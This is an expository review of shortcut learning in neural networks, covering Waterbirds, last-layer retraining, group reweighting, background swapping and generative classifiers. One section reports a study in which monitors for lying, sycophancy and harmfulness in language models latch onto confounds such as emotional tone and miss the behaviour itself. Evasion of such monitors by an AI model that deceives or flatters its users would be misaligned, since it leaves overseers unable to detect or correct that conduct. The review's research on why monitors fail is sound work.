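The researchers tested this on Waterbirds by keeping the bird's predictivity at 99% and varying the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds in the wrong setting fell much more than it would for the best possible classifier. Enlarging the bird, or removing patches or colour from the background, improved accuracy on these pictures. These improvements are stronger evidence that availability matters than the gap between the network and the best classifier. Availability is defined as whatever predictivity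 doesn't explain, so saying that a network prefers the background because it is more available doesn't explain much unless we can measure or change availability separately.

Hermann and colleagues also give a theory for very wide networks with one hidden layer. A linear network has no bias towards the more available cue. With ReLU, a common nonlinear function that replaces negative values with zero, the network is more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger product $a\mu$, where $a$ is the cue's strength and $\mu$ is how far apart it places the two classes. A cue that is right 90% of the time has a $\mu$ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a $\mu$ of 1.04, so the network would be more sensitive to the less reliable cue if that cue were 24% stronger.

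That figure shows only the direction of the bias. The proof uses an approximation for ReLU and assumes that the examples in each class vary very little. The difference in sensitivity appears only in the ninth derivative, so the theory gives little reason to expect a small difference in strength to cause a large bias.

Linear networks were almost unbiased in the experiments by Hermann and colleagues but relied heavily on a shortcut in those by Puli and colleagues. This is probably because Hermann and colleagues built their inputs from the two cues alone. There was no extra noise with which to memorise exceptions, and a linear classifier can cancel a difference in strength between the cues by adjusting its weights. Lim and colleagues add that assuming little variation within each class removes the effect of common and rare clusters. Nonlinearity is therefore one source of bias, but linear classifiers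 can be biased too.

### Does the cue learned first win?

Networks usually learn easy cues first, which makes it hard to tell whether training settles on them because they are easy or because they are learned first. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, separated the two explanations by changing the order of training. They trained networks to predict both an easy feature and a hard one, through separate outputs, so neither could replace the other. The easy feature was the value of one input digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd.

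The networks learned to identify both features perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for much more of the variation in the activations just before the output. Its share kept growing after the networks had learned it, while they were learning the hard feature.

Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Part of the remaining gap arose because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways, using different intermediate steps. When the researchers also counted activity related to those steps, training the hard feature first removed the gap, and slightly reversed it for some hard features.

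How often a feature appears can also affect how strongly a network represents it. Features present in 10% of the examples took up less of the activations than equally difficult features present in 50%. This is relevant to the many dog detectors in ImageNet networks.

These experiments show that a network can represent a feature weakly and still use it perfectly well. But the networks had to learn every feature, so we can't tell which of two features a network would rely on if either were enough.

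### Ranking the features of text

In an August 2026 study, researchers looked for a general ranking of cues in text. They trained classifiers to distinguish Spanish passages containing computer code from English prose, so language and content each predicted the label perfectly. When they then tested the classifiers on Spanish prose and English passages containing code, the classifiers sorted them by language.

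The study used 37 features, including whether a passage was in capital letters, sounded confident, gave medical information or contained a lie. For almost every pair, the researchers trained classifiers with the features matched in each of the two possible ways, which made 1,326 contests. They trained the classifiers on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, both by fine-tuning the whole model and by training a probe on its activations.

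They then gave each feature a strength score, similar to a chess rating. The difference between two scores predicts how firmly a classifier will follow one feature over the other. Scores calculated without a particular pair correctly predicted which of its two features the classifier would follow 92.4% of the time for fine-tuning and 96.5% for probes. If classifiers followed one feature over a second, and the second over a third, they almost always followed the first over the third.

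For probes, there is a simple explanation. Let $a$ be the direction in which one feature moves the average activations, and $b$ the direction for the other. The two training classes are centred on $a + b$ and $-a - b$, so a simple probe measures activations along $a + b$. A passage in which the features conflict is centred on $a - b$, and its score is

$$(a + b) \cdot (a - b) = \lvert a \rvert^2 - \lvert b \rvert^2$$

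The classifier relies more on the feature that moves the activations further. For the cows and camels, the background's measurement was three times as large as the shape's, and the same squaring gave it nine times the influence. This rule described the probes well but the fine-tuned models much less well. Fine-tuning can change the activations, so how far a feature moves them at the start is a poorer guide to which feature the model will use.

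Language and leetspeak, in which digits replace letters, were among the strongest features. Lying, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and harmfulness were among the weakest. This is a problem for classifiers trained to monitor a language model for such behaviour. If all the training examples of sycophancy involve users who want reassurance, the classifier may learn to detect those users and miss sycophancy towards anyone else.

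In one test, the researchers made every sentence of the lying passages blatantly false. A classifier trained on emotional lies and unemotional truths still labelled an unemotional passage full of falsehoods as "not emotional", with odds of about 270 to 1. In a 27-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned classifiers gave more weight to all safety-related features, particularly harmfulness. Telling a model in the prompt which feature to use also helped fine-tuned classifiers, but hardly affected probes.

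AI agents ran most of the study's experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The lead researcher thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but puts the chance that the overall story is correct at around 80%. The main worry is that one language model wrote the passages and another checked them. If the first model wrote lies in a distinctive style, for example, the classifiers could have been responding to the style.

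A single strength for each feature can't explain every result, either. Classifiers sometimes followed a different feature when the researchers reversed how the two were paired. For instance, a fine-tuned model learned mood when confident passages were happy and hedged ones sad, but learned confidence when the pairing was reversed. The ranking of features was also less consistent with six features instead of two.

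### The objective, the optimizer, the architecture or the data?

None of these explains all the results by itself. An objective that rewards only correct labels permits a shortcut but doesn't require one if the core feature is fully reliable. Changing the loss helped in the experiments by Puli and colleagues, where some examples contradicted the shortcut. But the advice in their paper's title not to blame the data goes too far, because when two cues agree in every training picture, no loss based on the labels can show which one people meant. All these experiments used discriminative objectives, so they don't show whether a generative one would do better.

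The optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, affects how much more an easy cue contributes than a harder one. Adam, a popular optimizer, divides each weight's steps by the size of its recent gradients. In the example where cows and camels always match their backgrounds, Adam would therefore change the background and shape weights at the same rate. The background would contribute three times as much as the shape instead of nine times, but it would still decide the answer for a cow on sand. Consistent with this, *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* found the same extreme bias with several optimizers.

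A network's architecture helps determine which cues are easy. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to identify colour, texture and shape together, ordinary convolutional networks represented colour most strongly. ResNets, whose extra connections let information skip layers, represented shape most strongly, although both kinds of network learned colour fastest.

Earlier training also matters. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) looked for misleading cues in a large collection of sentence pairs, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The word "never", for example, is more common in contradictions. They found ten such cues, had a language model edit them out of sentences while keeping the meaning, and checked whether classifiers changed their predictions.

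BERT, a language model from 2018, relied on nine of the ten cues after training on the collection. RoBERTa, which has almost the same design but was pretrained on much more text, relied on six. Both had trained on the same sentence pairs, so a network won't necessarily use a correlation that is present in its data. Some edits removed several cues at once, which makes the exact counts less certain than the difference between the models.

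Changing the training data is still the most direct way to change which feature a network learns, as with the image networks trained on random backgrounds. In the August 2026 study, the researchers added passages in which the features conflicted and labelled them by the weaker feature. The effect depended on the number of these passages rather than their share of the training set, just as the number of exceptions mattered in the margin calculation.

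But exceptions don't always work. The researchers also trained classifiers on three of the four combinations of two features, again using the weaker feature to label the combination in which they conflicted. When tested on the fourth combination, the classifiers were correct in 69% of cases. They consistently failed when one feature was much stronger than the other, and most of those failures involved safety-related behaviour such as lying.

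## Is the object not learned, or learned and not used?

A network that fails to recognize a cow on a beach may have learned about cows but given the animal too little weight. That would be a smaller fault than not learning about cows at all, and easier to repair. Researchers tell the two faults apart by replacing only the last layer.

### How last-layer retraining works

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used the following procedure:

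1. Train a network in the usual way on a collection in which the background predicts the label.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze all the other weights, so that the features can no longer change.
3. Run a second, smaller collection through the frozen network and record the features of each picture. In this collection every combination of class and background is equally common, so the background doesn't predict the label.
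4. Train a new last layer on the recorded features.

In the earlier linear classifier for cows on grass and camels on sand, the background outweighed the animal's shape, so a cow on sand was given a 2.5% probability of being a cow. If we refit the two weights on equal numbers of all four combinations of animal and background, the background's weight is zero and the shape contributes 4.6 to the score instead of 0.5. The cow on sand now gets a probability of 99%, although its shape and background measurements haven't changed. But if the network had never developed a shape detector, there would be no shape measurement to reweight, and the refitted classifier would do no better than chance.

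Waterbirds consists of pictures of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The smallest of the four groups in its second collection has 133 pictures, so a balanced set has only 532. ResNet-50 computes 2,048 features, which is far too many to weight reliably from so few pictures. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes many of them to exactly zero, and averaged the results from ten random balanced sets. When they instead retrained every layer from scratch on the balanced pictures, worst-group accuracy was 35.6%.

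### Worst-group accuracy before and after

They tested the method on two image collections and two text collections. In CelebA, which contains celebrity photographs, the task is to decide whether a person is blond, and 94% of the blond people are women. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide how two sentences are related, and words such as "never" are associated with contradictions. In CivilComments, the task is to recognise toxic comments, which mention groups such as women or Muslims more often than other comments do.

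The last column of the table is for Group DRO, which trains the whole network to lower the loss of whichever group is doing worst. It requires a group label for every training example.

| Collection | Ordinary training | New last layer | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

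Training a new last layer worked about as well as retraining the whole network with group labels. But it lowered accuracy on data like the training data, where the background is good evidence of the class. Average accuracy on Waterbirds, with the groups in their training proportions, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

Some of the gain could come from the larger share of waterbirds in the balanced set, where they make up half of the pictures, compared with less than a quarter in the training set. Retraining on the balanced set should make the last layer call more birds waterbirds, whatever it does with the background. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) repeated the experiment in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and reported each group separately. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 92.6% on waterbirds on land and from 86.5% to 91.3% on landbirds on water.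 A general shift towards "waterbird" would have lowered accuracy on landbirds on water, so the new layer must have relied less on the background.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested ordinary networks, with their original last layers, on birds against plain grey. A network trained on data with no exceptions to the correlation got 38.4% of its worst group right on the usual pictures and 94% on grey. It could already use the bird to answer, but the background outweighed it, so "learned and not used" doesn't quite describe these networks.

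The logits fit this explanation. The logit for a whole picture was close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone. For example, if a duck adds 2 to the "waterbird" logit and a forest subtracts 3, the total is −1, which gives "waterbird" a probability of 27%. The same duck on a grey background gets 88%.

### Where did the bird features come from?

All these image networks were pretrained on ImageNet. Kirichenko and colleagues also tried leaving out either the pretraining or the training on the new collection. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

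| Network | Waterbirds, original last layer | Waterbirds, new last layer | CelebA, original last layer | CelebA, new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, then trained on the collection | 74.9% | 92.9% | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| Trained on the collection from scratch | 6.9% | 53.9% | 39.8% | 85.0% |
| Pretrained only | – | 88.7% | – | 73.1% |

Without pretraining, the network's features for Waterbirds did barely better than chance on the worst group, even with a new last layer. Features learned from ImageNet alone did far better. So most of the pretrained network's bird features came from ImageNet, and the Waterbirds result is weak evidence of what a network learns when it is trained only to separate two kinds of bird on backgrounds that predict the class.

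*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) reports an even clearer case. A large convolutional network pretrained on the full ImageNet collection, whose classes include many of the same bird species, reached 94.0% on Waterbirds with only a new last layer. Training the whole network on Waterbirds beforehand raised this to 94.3%. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds shouldn't be the main test of how well a method learns features.

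This counts partly against the claim about discriminative training and partly for it. ImageNet pretraining is discriminative, so training with labels can produce good features for birds. But the ImageNet labels required the network to tell many birds and other objects apart, so good bird features are what we would expect if the features depend on the list of classes.

CelebA is better evidence than Waterbirds that a network can learn the core feature while relying on the spurious one, because pretraining made little difference there. CelebA has about 163,000 training pictures, compared with 4,795 in Waterbirds, and hair colour is probably easier to detect than the kind of bird. We can't tell from this comparison which of these differences mattered more.

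### When does an easy cue suppress a harder one?

Earlier experiments on simplicity bias and gradient starvation suggested that an easy cue can keep a network from learning a harder one. Kirichenko and colleagues looked for this effect by varying how reliable the easy cue was. They trained a small network from scratch to sort coloured handwritten digits into five classes, each with a usual colour. When colour and class were uncorrelated, the network's worst-group accuracy was 94.5%.

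| Digits in their class's usual colour | Original last layer | New last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

With a 95% correlation, accuracy was 53.7 points lower than with no correlation. Fitting a new last layer recovered 50.8 of those points, so nearly all of the loss came from the last layer's weights. With a perfect correlation, accuracy was still 17 points lower after the refit, so the features were worse too. The damage to the features may be greater than this gap, because even a network with random weights preserves some information about a digit's shape.

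The researchers accounted for this problem in a second experiment, which again used pictures that joined a simple digit to something harder. The top half was always a 0 or a 1, and the bottom half was another digit, an item of clothing, or a photograph of a car or truck. When the halves were perfectly correlated, the networks relied on the top half alone and got every picture in their worst group wrong.

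With a new last layer, the networks could still classify the bottom half quite well in the versions with digits and clothing. For comparison, the researchers also gave a new last layer to a network that had trained only on the 0s and 1s, with no bottom half. It told coats from dresses with 92.1% accuracy and cars from trucks with 61.4%. Under a perfect correlation, the networks that had trained on both halves did no better than this on clothing or vehicles. Training on both halves clearly helped only with the second digit, where accuracy was about 99% against 92%.

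So the networks had apparently learned nothing about cars and trucks that they wouldn't have learned from the digits 0 and 1 alone. This agrees with the simplicity-bias experiments. But when the halves disagreed in 1% of the training pictures, a new last layer could classify the harder half almost as well as if the network had trained on that half alone. The exceptions keep the loss from vanishing when the network has learned only the easy cue, so training can still reduce the loss by learning the harder one.

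Pretraining can make up for a lack of pictures that break the correlation. On CelebA, a pretrained network that was then trained without the minority group had a worst-group accuracy of 21.7%, and replacing its last layer raised this to 89.0%. Suppression therefore seems most likely when a network starts from scratch, the core feature is hard to learn, and few or no pictures break the correlation.

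The weights and the features can also both be at fault. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer of an ImageNet network on pictures in which a program had replaced the original textures. When shape and texture indicated different classes, the share of decisions that followed shape rose from 21% to 34%. In a network trained entirely on the altered pictures, the share was 81%.

Classes with few examples may be more vulnerable. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition*, trained one network on equal numbers of pictures from 100 classes and another on a version in which some classes were rare. Maps of the areas that contributed most to each answer were similar across the two networks for common classes, but much less so for rare ones. In one example, the map for a speedboat had shifted from the boat to the sea. A handful of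 speedboat pictures may all show open water, which would make water seem a reliable sign of a speedboat. But such maps are only a rough guide to what a network uses, and without refitting the last layer we can't tell whether the boat features were missing or had too little weight.

### Why a readable feature may not be a used one

A new last layer is a kind of probe. Training it finds the weights that best extract the answer from the features, and these needn't resemble the network's original ones. For example, a probe could tell coats from dresses with 92% accuracy using the features of the network trained on 0s and 1s, even though that network had never seen clothing.

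For the last layer, we can write the difference between reading and using in one line. Suppose a probe reads a feature along the direction $v$, and $w$ is the difference between the templates of two classes. If we move the activations a distance $\delta$ along $v$, the difference between the two logits changes by

$$\delta\,(w \cdot v)$$

The probe can be perfectly accurate even when $w \cdot v$ is zero and the feature therefore has no effect on the choice between those classes. Earlier layers have no such simple formula, because a feature's effect there depends on everything the later layers do.

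To show that a network uses a feature, a researcher has to change the feature and see whether the answer changes. The grey backgrounds change it at the input, and Wang and Lu's experiment changes it inside the network. They argue that because the background's influence spreads to other activations, a correction near the end may change only how the network turns its activations into an answer. Their correction rebuilds the affected activations at an earlier layer, chosen separately for each picture, and needs a mask showing where the misleading cue is.

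Le and colleagues found a possible example of such mixing in a network that classifies skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions in the training pictures have a coloured patch stuck to the skin beside them, and none of the malignant ones do. Some neurons responded to the lesion and others to the patch. A third kind responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. The new last layer kept some neurons of this third kind. No single weight can keep such a neuron's response to lesions and discard its response to patches, although other neurons might cancel part of the patch response. Le and colleagues inferred what the neurons respond to from maps of a few examples, which they concede may be inaccurate.

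Their accuracy figures are also hard to interpret:

| Group | Original last layer | New last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, with patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, with patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Benign lesions were about eight times as common as malignant ones in training, but the two were equally common in the refit. That alone would make the new layer predict "malignant" more often, which could explain much of the rise in accuracy on malignant lesions without patches and the fall on benign ones without patches. After the refit, accuracy was higher with a patch than without one for both kinds of lesion. A patch can't be evidence for both "benign" and "malignant" unless the network can distinguish two kinds of patch. The researchers had pasted the patches onto the malignant pictures by computer, so the network may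 have learned to recognise the pasting.

### Do the remedies change the features?

Group reweighting keeps the cross-entropy loss but weights each picture in inverse proportion to the size of its group. In Waterbirds, a picture of a waterbird on land counts 62 times as much as one of a landbird on land. All four groups then have the same total weight, so the background no longer predicts the label. If cross-entropy itself made networks depend on backgrounds, reweighting shouldn't help.

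Izmailov and colleagues measured how much of the benefit of such methods comes from better features. They trained networks with each method, recorded worst-group accuracy, then replaced each network's last layer with a new one.

| Training method | Waterbirds, original last layer | Waterbirds, new last layer | CelebA, original last layer | CelebA, new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.9% | 91.1% | 44.0% | 89.4% |
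| Group reweighting | 67.7% | 91.3% | 49.1% | 85.4% |
| Group reweighting, stopped early | 77.4% | 90.7% | 83.7% | 89.8% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 90.7% | 89.9% | 90.6% | 91.1% |

The methods differ by up to 47 points with their original last layers, but with new last layers they differ by less than 2 points on Waterbirds and less than 6 on CelebA. Group DRO's advantage therefore came almost entirely from its last layer. However, all the networks started from the same pretrained features, which may be one reason they ended up with similar features.

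Group reweighting helped much less when training ran to the end. The earlier margin calculation suggests this is because the largest margin doesn't depend on how heavily each picture is weighted, so the network can still memorise the 56 waterbirds on land and keep using the background to classify the rest.

Background swapping changes the pictures themselves. To automate it, Roder and Schweighofer first trained a small network to mark which parts of a picture belong to the bird, using 287 pictures that one person had labelled by hand in a little over four hours. A second program filled the hole the bird left in each background. They then pasted the birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds and trained the classifier on the results with ordinary cross-entropy.

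| Method | Worst group, with exceptions in training | Worst group, without exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| New last layer | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Background swapping | over 92.7% | 92.2% |

The refit without exceptions failed because the new last layer was fitted only to pictures in which the bird matched the background. The features were probably not the cause. In the experiments by Kirichenko and colleagues, a network that had also been trained without exceptions reached 89.9% when only the refit included them.

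The quality of the filled-in backgrounds hardly mattered. Filling the hole with the picture's average colour worked nearly as well as using a program built for the purpose. Labelling too little of the bird did much more harm than labelling too much, presumably because parts of the bird then remained in the background.

Roder and Schweighofer also built a dataset of generated pictures of four types of vehicle, with each type shown in different surroundings in training and testing. Worst-group accuracy was 9.5% with ordinary training, 9.2% with a new last layer and 87.2% with background swapping. On the hardest version of a test with four dog breeds, swapping raised worst-group accuracy only from 51.3% to 64.3%.

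These results agree with the earlier experiment on random backgrounds. But swapping retrains the whole network, so the results don't show whether it improves the features or only the weights the last layer gives them. Training new last layers on the same balanced pictures, for both the ordinary networks and those trained with swapping, would help answer this.

### What if nobody knows which feature is spurious?

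Someone who swaps backgrounds has already decided that the background is the problem. Swapping them does nothing about a coloured patch on the skin, a collar on a dog or the traces left by a camera. Group reweighting and Group DRO also need a list of groups, and a group missing from it can end up worse off.

Suppose one classifier has error rates of 10% and 20% on two listed groups and 15% on a third, unlisted group. Another has error rates of 15% on both listed groups and 40% on the unlisted one. Group DRO ranks the second classifier higher because its worst error rate on a listed group is lower. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove a general result of this kind in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*. Any set of groups contains at least one group such that, if it is left out, either ordinary training is already optimal for the remaining groups, or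 some optimal solution for them does worse on the omitted group than ordinary training would. The proof shows that such harm can occur, but it does not show that it is common.

Some methods are designed to work without the list by finding the network's mistakes. Gourabathina and colleagues take examples where a trained network gives the correct label a low probability, find the few directions in which their features vary most, and correct the logits along those directions only. The features stay frozen, so any improvement comes from information the network already had. In tests on seven datasets without any group labels, this method had the best worst-group accuracy on five and was within 0.9 points of the best on the other two. On two sets of hospital records, it improved on ordinary training by 0.9 and 6.1 points. On the first set, two older methods that also give extra weight to mistakes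 did substantially worse than ordinary training.

Such methods depend on the network making mistakes that reveal what it relies on. If every cow in the collection stands on grass, a network that relies on the grass classifies all of them confidently and correctly. One of the two older methods refits the last layer with extra weight on the pictures the network handles badly. In Roder and Schweighofer's tests on Waterbirds, this method reached 78.6% accuracy on the worst group when the training pictures included exceptions and 22.2% when they didn't.

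## Would a network that models images learn different features?

The remedies discussed so far all keep a discriminative objective. A generative classifier has to model the whole picture of a cow, including the parts that don't help distinguish a cow from a camel. It might therefore learn features that a discriminative classifier never needs.

### Two routes to the same probabilities

With unlimited data and a correct model, discriminative and generative classifiers learn the same $p(y \mid x)$. In the example with dogs and cats, we found the weights by a generative method, counting how often each trait occurs in each species, and those weights also had the lowest cross-entropy. A perfect generative classifier would also represent that dogs have fur, but it would give the lawn the same weight as a perfect discriminative one.

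Any difference in practice must come from limited data, imperfect models or the training process. The simplest generative classifier, naive Bayes, assumes that features are independent within each class and multiplies their likelihood ratios, which is equivalent to adding the logarithms of those ratios. Its discriminative counterpart, logistic regression, also adds up weighted features but chooses the weights by minimising cross-entropy. According to lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the two produce identical classifiers with unlimited data if the independence assumption is correct. If it isn't, logistic regression may compensate by adjusting its weights.

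Suppose every outdoor photograph shows both grass and sky, and a classifier has a detector for each. Naive Bayes counts the outdoor setting twice. For the furry, short-snouted animal on the lawn, this raises its probability of "dog" from the correct 42% to 72%. Logistic regression would divide the weight between grass and sky and still give 42%. So a crude model of images, such as naive Bayes, can rely on the background more than a discriminative classifier does.

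A generative model can also rely less on the background. In the example with the wall, naive Bayes would ignore the wall, because its average brightness is the same for both species. Its accuracy would be 62%, compared with 84% for the classifier that subtracts the wall's brightness. In the building with brighter walls, naive Bayes would still be right 62% of the time, while the other classifier would fall to 58%.

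### Learning from fewer examples

Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, compared how quickly naive Bayes and logistic regression learn. They proved that, with enough data, logistic regression makes no more errors than naive Bayes. Both methods compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, and logistic regression approaches the best such rule. (The proof concerns a version that minimises errors instead of cross-entropy.)

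However, naive Bayes can approach its own, possibly higher, error rate with far fewer examples. It estimates each probability separately by counting, such as the share of dogs with long snouts, and the chance of a bad estimate falls exponentially as the number of examples grows. If there are $n$ yes-or-no features and two classes, a sufficient number of photographs per class is

$$m = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{4n}{\delta}$$

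where $\varepsilon$ is the largest error we will accept in any estimate and $\delta$ is the chance that at least one estimate is worse than that. For estimates within 5 percentage points, with 95% certainty, 100 features require about 1,800 photographs per class and 10,000 features about 2,700. Logistic regression can need a number of examples proportional to the number of features. For accurate estimates to produce accurate answers, the classes also have to differ clearly enough, for instance because many features carry some information about the label.

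Ng and Jordan tested this on 15 small datasets. Naive Bayes often did better at first, but logistic regression usually caught up or overtook it as the number of examples grew. The main exceptions were datasets too small for logistic regression to catch up. Xue and Titterington questioned this pattern in *Comment on “On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers”* after further experiments and simulations.

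The faster learning also depends on the independence assumption. Linear discriminant analysis is generative too, but it estimates how all the features vary together. Ng and Jordan point out that this takes a number of examples at least proportional to the number of features, so it can't learn much faster than logistic regression.

Researchers also face this choice when they train a new last layer on frozen features. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, note that logistic regression is the default for this and that few people have studied the alternatives. Ng and Jordan's results concern new examples that resemble the training data, so we can't infer from them which method would do better on an image of a cow on a beach.

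### How a diffusion model classifies

Naive Bayes is far too simple to model photographs. Modern generative classifiers often use a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. During training, a program adds random noise to a picture, and the network has to predict the noise from the noisy picture and the label. If $x$ is the picture and $\epsilon$ is the noise, the noisy picture is

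$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x + \sqrt{1 - a_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $a_t$ is near 1 for a little noise and near 0 for a lot.

To classify a new picture, the program adds noise to it and has the network predict the noise once under each label. It repeats this with many random samples of noise and chooses the label with the smallest average error:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_y\ \text{average of}\ \lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, y) - \epsilon \rVert^2$$

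Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction. A small error means the picture is probable under that label, because the average error, suitably weighted across noise levels, gives an approximate bound on $\log p(x \mid y)$. The rule assumes that the classes are equally common.

The error covers the whole picture, including the background. The table shows hypothetical errors on a picture of a cow on sand, for a model trained mostly on cows on grass and camels on sand.

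| Part of the picture | Error with the label "cow" | Error with the label "camel" |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | 40 | 52 |
| Sand | 68 | 60 |
| Total | 108 | 112 |

The network reconstructs the animal better with the label "cow" than with the label "camel", but it reconstructs the sand worse. The improvement on the animal is larger, so the answer is "cow". If the error on the sand under "cow" were 75 instead of 68, the answer would be "camel". A generative classifier can therefore learn what a cow looks like and still get the answer wrong because of the background.

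A good model would at least count the sand as evidence only once, because when part of the picture clearly shows sand, the label adds little to a prediction of the rest of the beach. A poor model might count the sand repeatedly, as naive Bayes does with grass and sky.

### Do generative classifiers avoid shortcuts?

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tested the idea on Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments, Camelyon and FMoW. Camelyon contains tissue images from three hospitals for training and from a fourth for testing. FMoW contains satellite images, and its test uses images taken after the training images and measures accuracy in the region where the classifier does worst.

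The researchers trained diffusion models on images and compared them with ResNets. For text, they trained a language model to predict each word of a comment from the label and the words before it. To classify a comment, they ran the model once with each label and chose the label that made the whole comment most probable. They chose settings by accuracy on data like the training data, without using information about the spurious features.

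In the table, "ordinary" is accuracy on data like the training data. "Shifted" is worst-group accuracy or, for Camelyon, accuracy at the new hospital. The middle column gives the best shifted accuracy among the discriminative methods tested, including three designed for imbalanced or misleading data.

| Collection | Standard, ordinary | Standard, shifted | Best discriminative, shifted | Generative, ordinary | Generative, shifted |
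|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 95.2% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 62.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The generative classifiers did best on all five shifted tests, but on CelebA they were only half a point ahead of a discriminative method that trains on equal numbers of examples from each class. On CivilComments, their ordinary accuracy was almost 11 points lower than the standard classifier's. If the worst group there consists of toxic comments, a classifier that labels more comments as toxic could do better on that group while losing accuracy overall.

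The improvement on Waterbirds is much larger, but the networks differed in more than their objective. The diffusion model had a different design from ResNet-50 and many more parameters, 395 million compared with 26 million. Li and colleagues found that larger ResNets did no better, so size is unlikely to explain the improvement, but the design could.

All the classifiers were trained from scratch, but the diffusion models worked on images compressed by a separate, pretrained network. Replacing this network with a simple compression method fitted only to the Waterbirds images lowered worst-group accuracy from 79.4% to 61.7%. More than a third of the improvement over the standard classifier therefore depended on the pretrained network. On Camelyon, the simple method raised accuracy from 90.8% to 93.8%.

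### Better features or better weights?

Retraining the last layer can help separate these explanations. Li and colleagues tested this method without group labels, so it could balance the classes but not the backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues used group labels and pretrained networks, and got better results than the generative classifiers on both Waterbirds and CelebA. Someone who has a pretrained network and knows which feature is spurious therefore has less reason to switch to a generative classifier.

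Their networks trained from scratch are a closer comparison. With a new last layer fitted to balanced groups, those networks reached 53.9% on Waterbirds and 85.0% on CelebA, while the generative classifiers reached 79.4% and 69.4%. On CelebA, the discriminative features evidently contained enough information about hair colour to outperform the generative classifier, so its lead over ordinary training doesn't require better features. On Waterbirds, the discriminative features gave lower accuracy even with a last layer fitted using group labels, which the generative classifier didn't use. This suggests that the generative network had learned more about birds. However, the two studies used different networks and training procedures, and the simple compression method reduces the difference on Waterbirds to about 8 points.

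Li and colleagues also plotted accuracy on ordinary data against accuracy on shifted data for many training runs. On CelebA and CivilComments, generative classifiers did better under the shift than discriminative ones with the same ordinary accuracy. On Waterbirds and FMoW, both kinds followed the same trend, and the generative ones were more accurate on both ordinary and shifted data. Their success on Waterbirds may have come from recognising birds better in general, not from being especially resistant to misleading backgrounds. The researchers also fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on CelebA, which improved its results but didn't significantly close the gap with the generative classifiers.

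### The same network with the label moved

The best-controlled test used CivilComments. Li and colleagues trained language models of the same design and size with three objectives.

| Objective | Ordinary accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the label from the comment, $p(y \mid x)$ | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| Predict the comment, then the label, $p(x)$ and $p(y \mid x)$ | 91.7% | 35.4% |
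| Predict the comment from the label, $p(x \mid y)$ | 79.8% | 61.4% |

Worst-group accuracy improved only when the label came before the comment and the network had to use the label to predict the words. Modelling the comments made no difference by itself.

This is surprising, because the last two objectives are closely related mathematically. The probability of a comment and its label together is the same in either order:

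$$\log p(x) + \log p(y \mid x) = \log p(y) + \log p(x \mid y)$$

A perfect model would therefore give the same answers either way, so the difference must come from how a real network learns. When the label comes at the end, it is only one of perhaps hundreds of predictions, and the network can get it right using a few telling words. When the label comes at the start, predicting each word gives the network another chance to learn how toxic comments differ from others.

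The discriminative model in this test was unusually weak. Its worst-group accuracy was 35.7%, while the main comparison's standard classifier, which has a different design, reached 53.3%. Changing the objective raised accuracy by 26 points in the matched test, but the result was only 8 points above the stronger classifier.

Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to a steadier training signal. They measured the size of the gradient for individual comments, treating toxic comments about Black people as the minority group. In the discriminative model, the majority's gradient soon almost vanished, while the minority's started high and later decayed, as gradient starvation predicts. In the generative model, the two groups' gradients were similar and grew slightly during training, because a network can always make a particular comment a little more probable.

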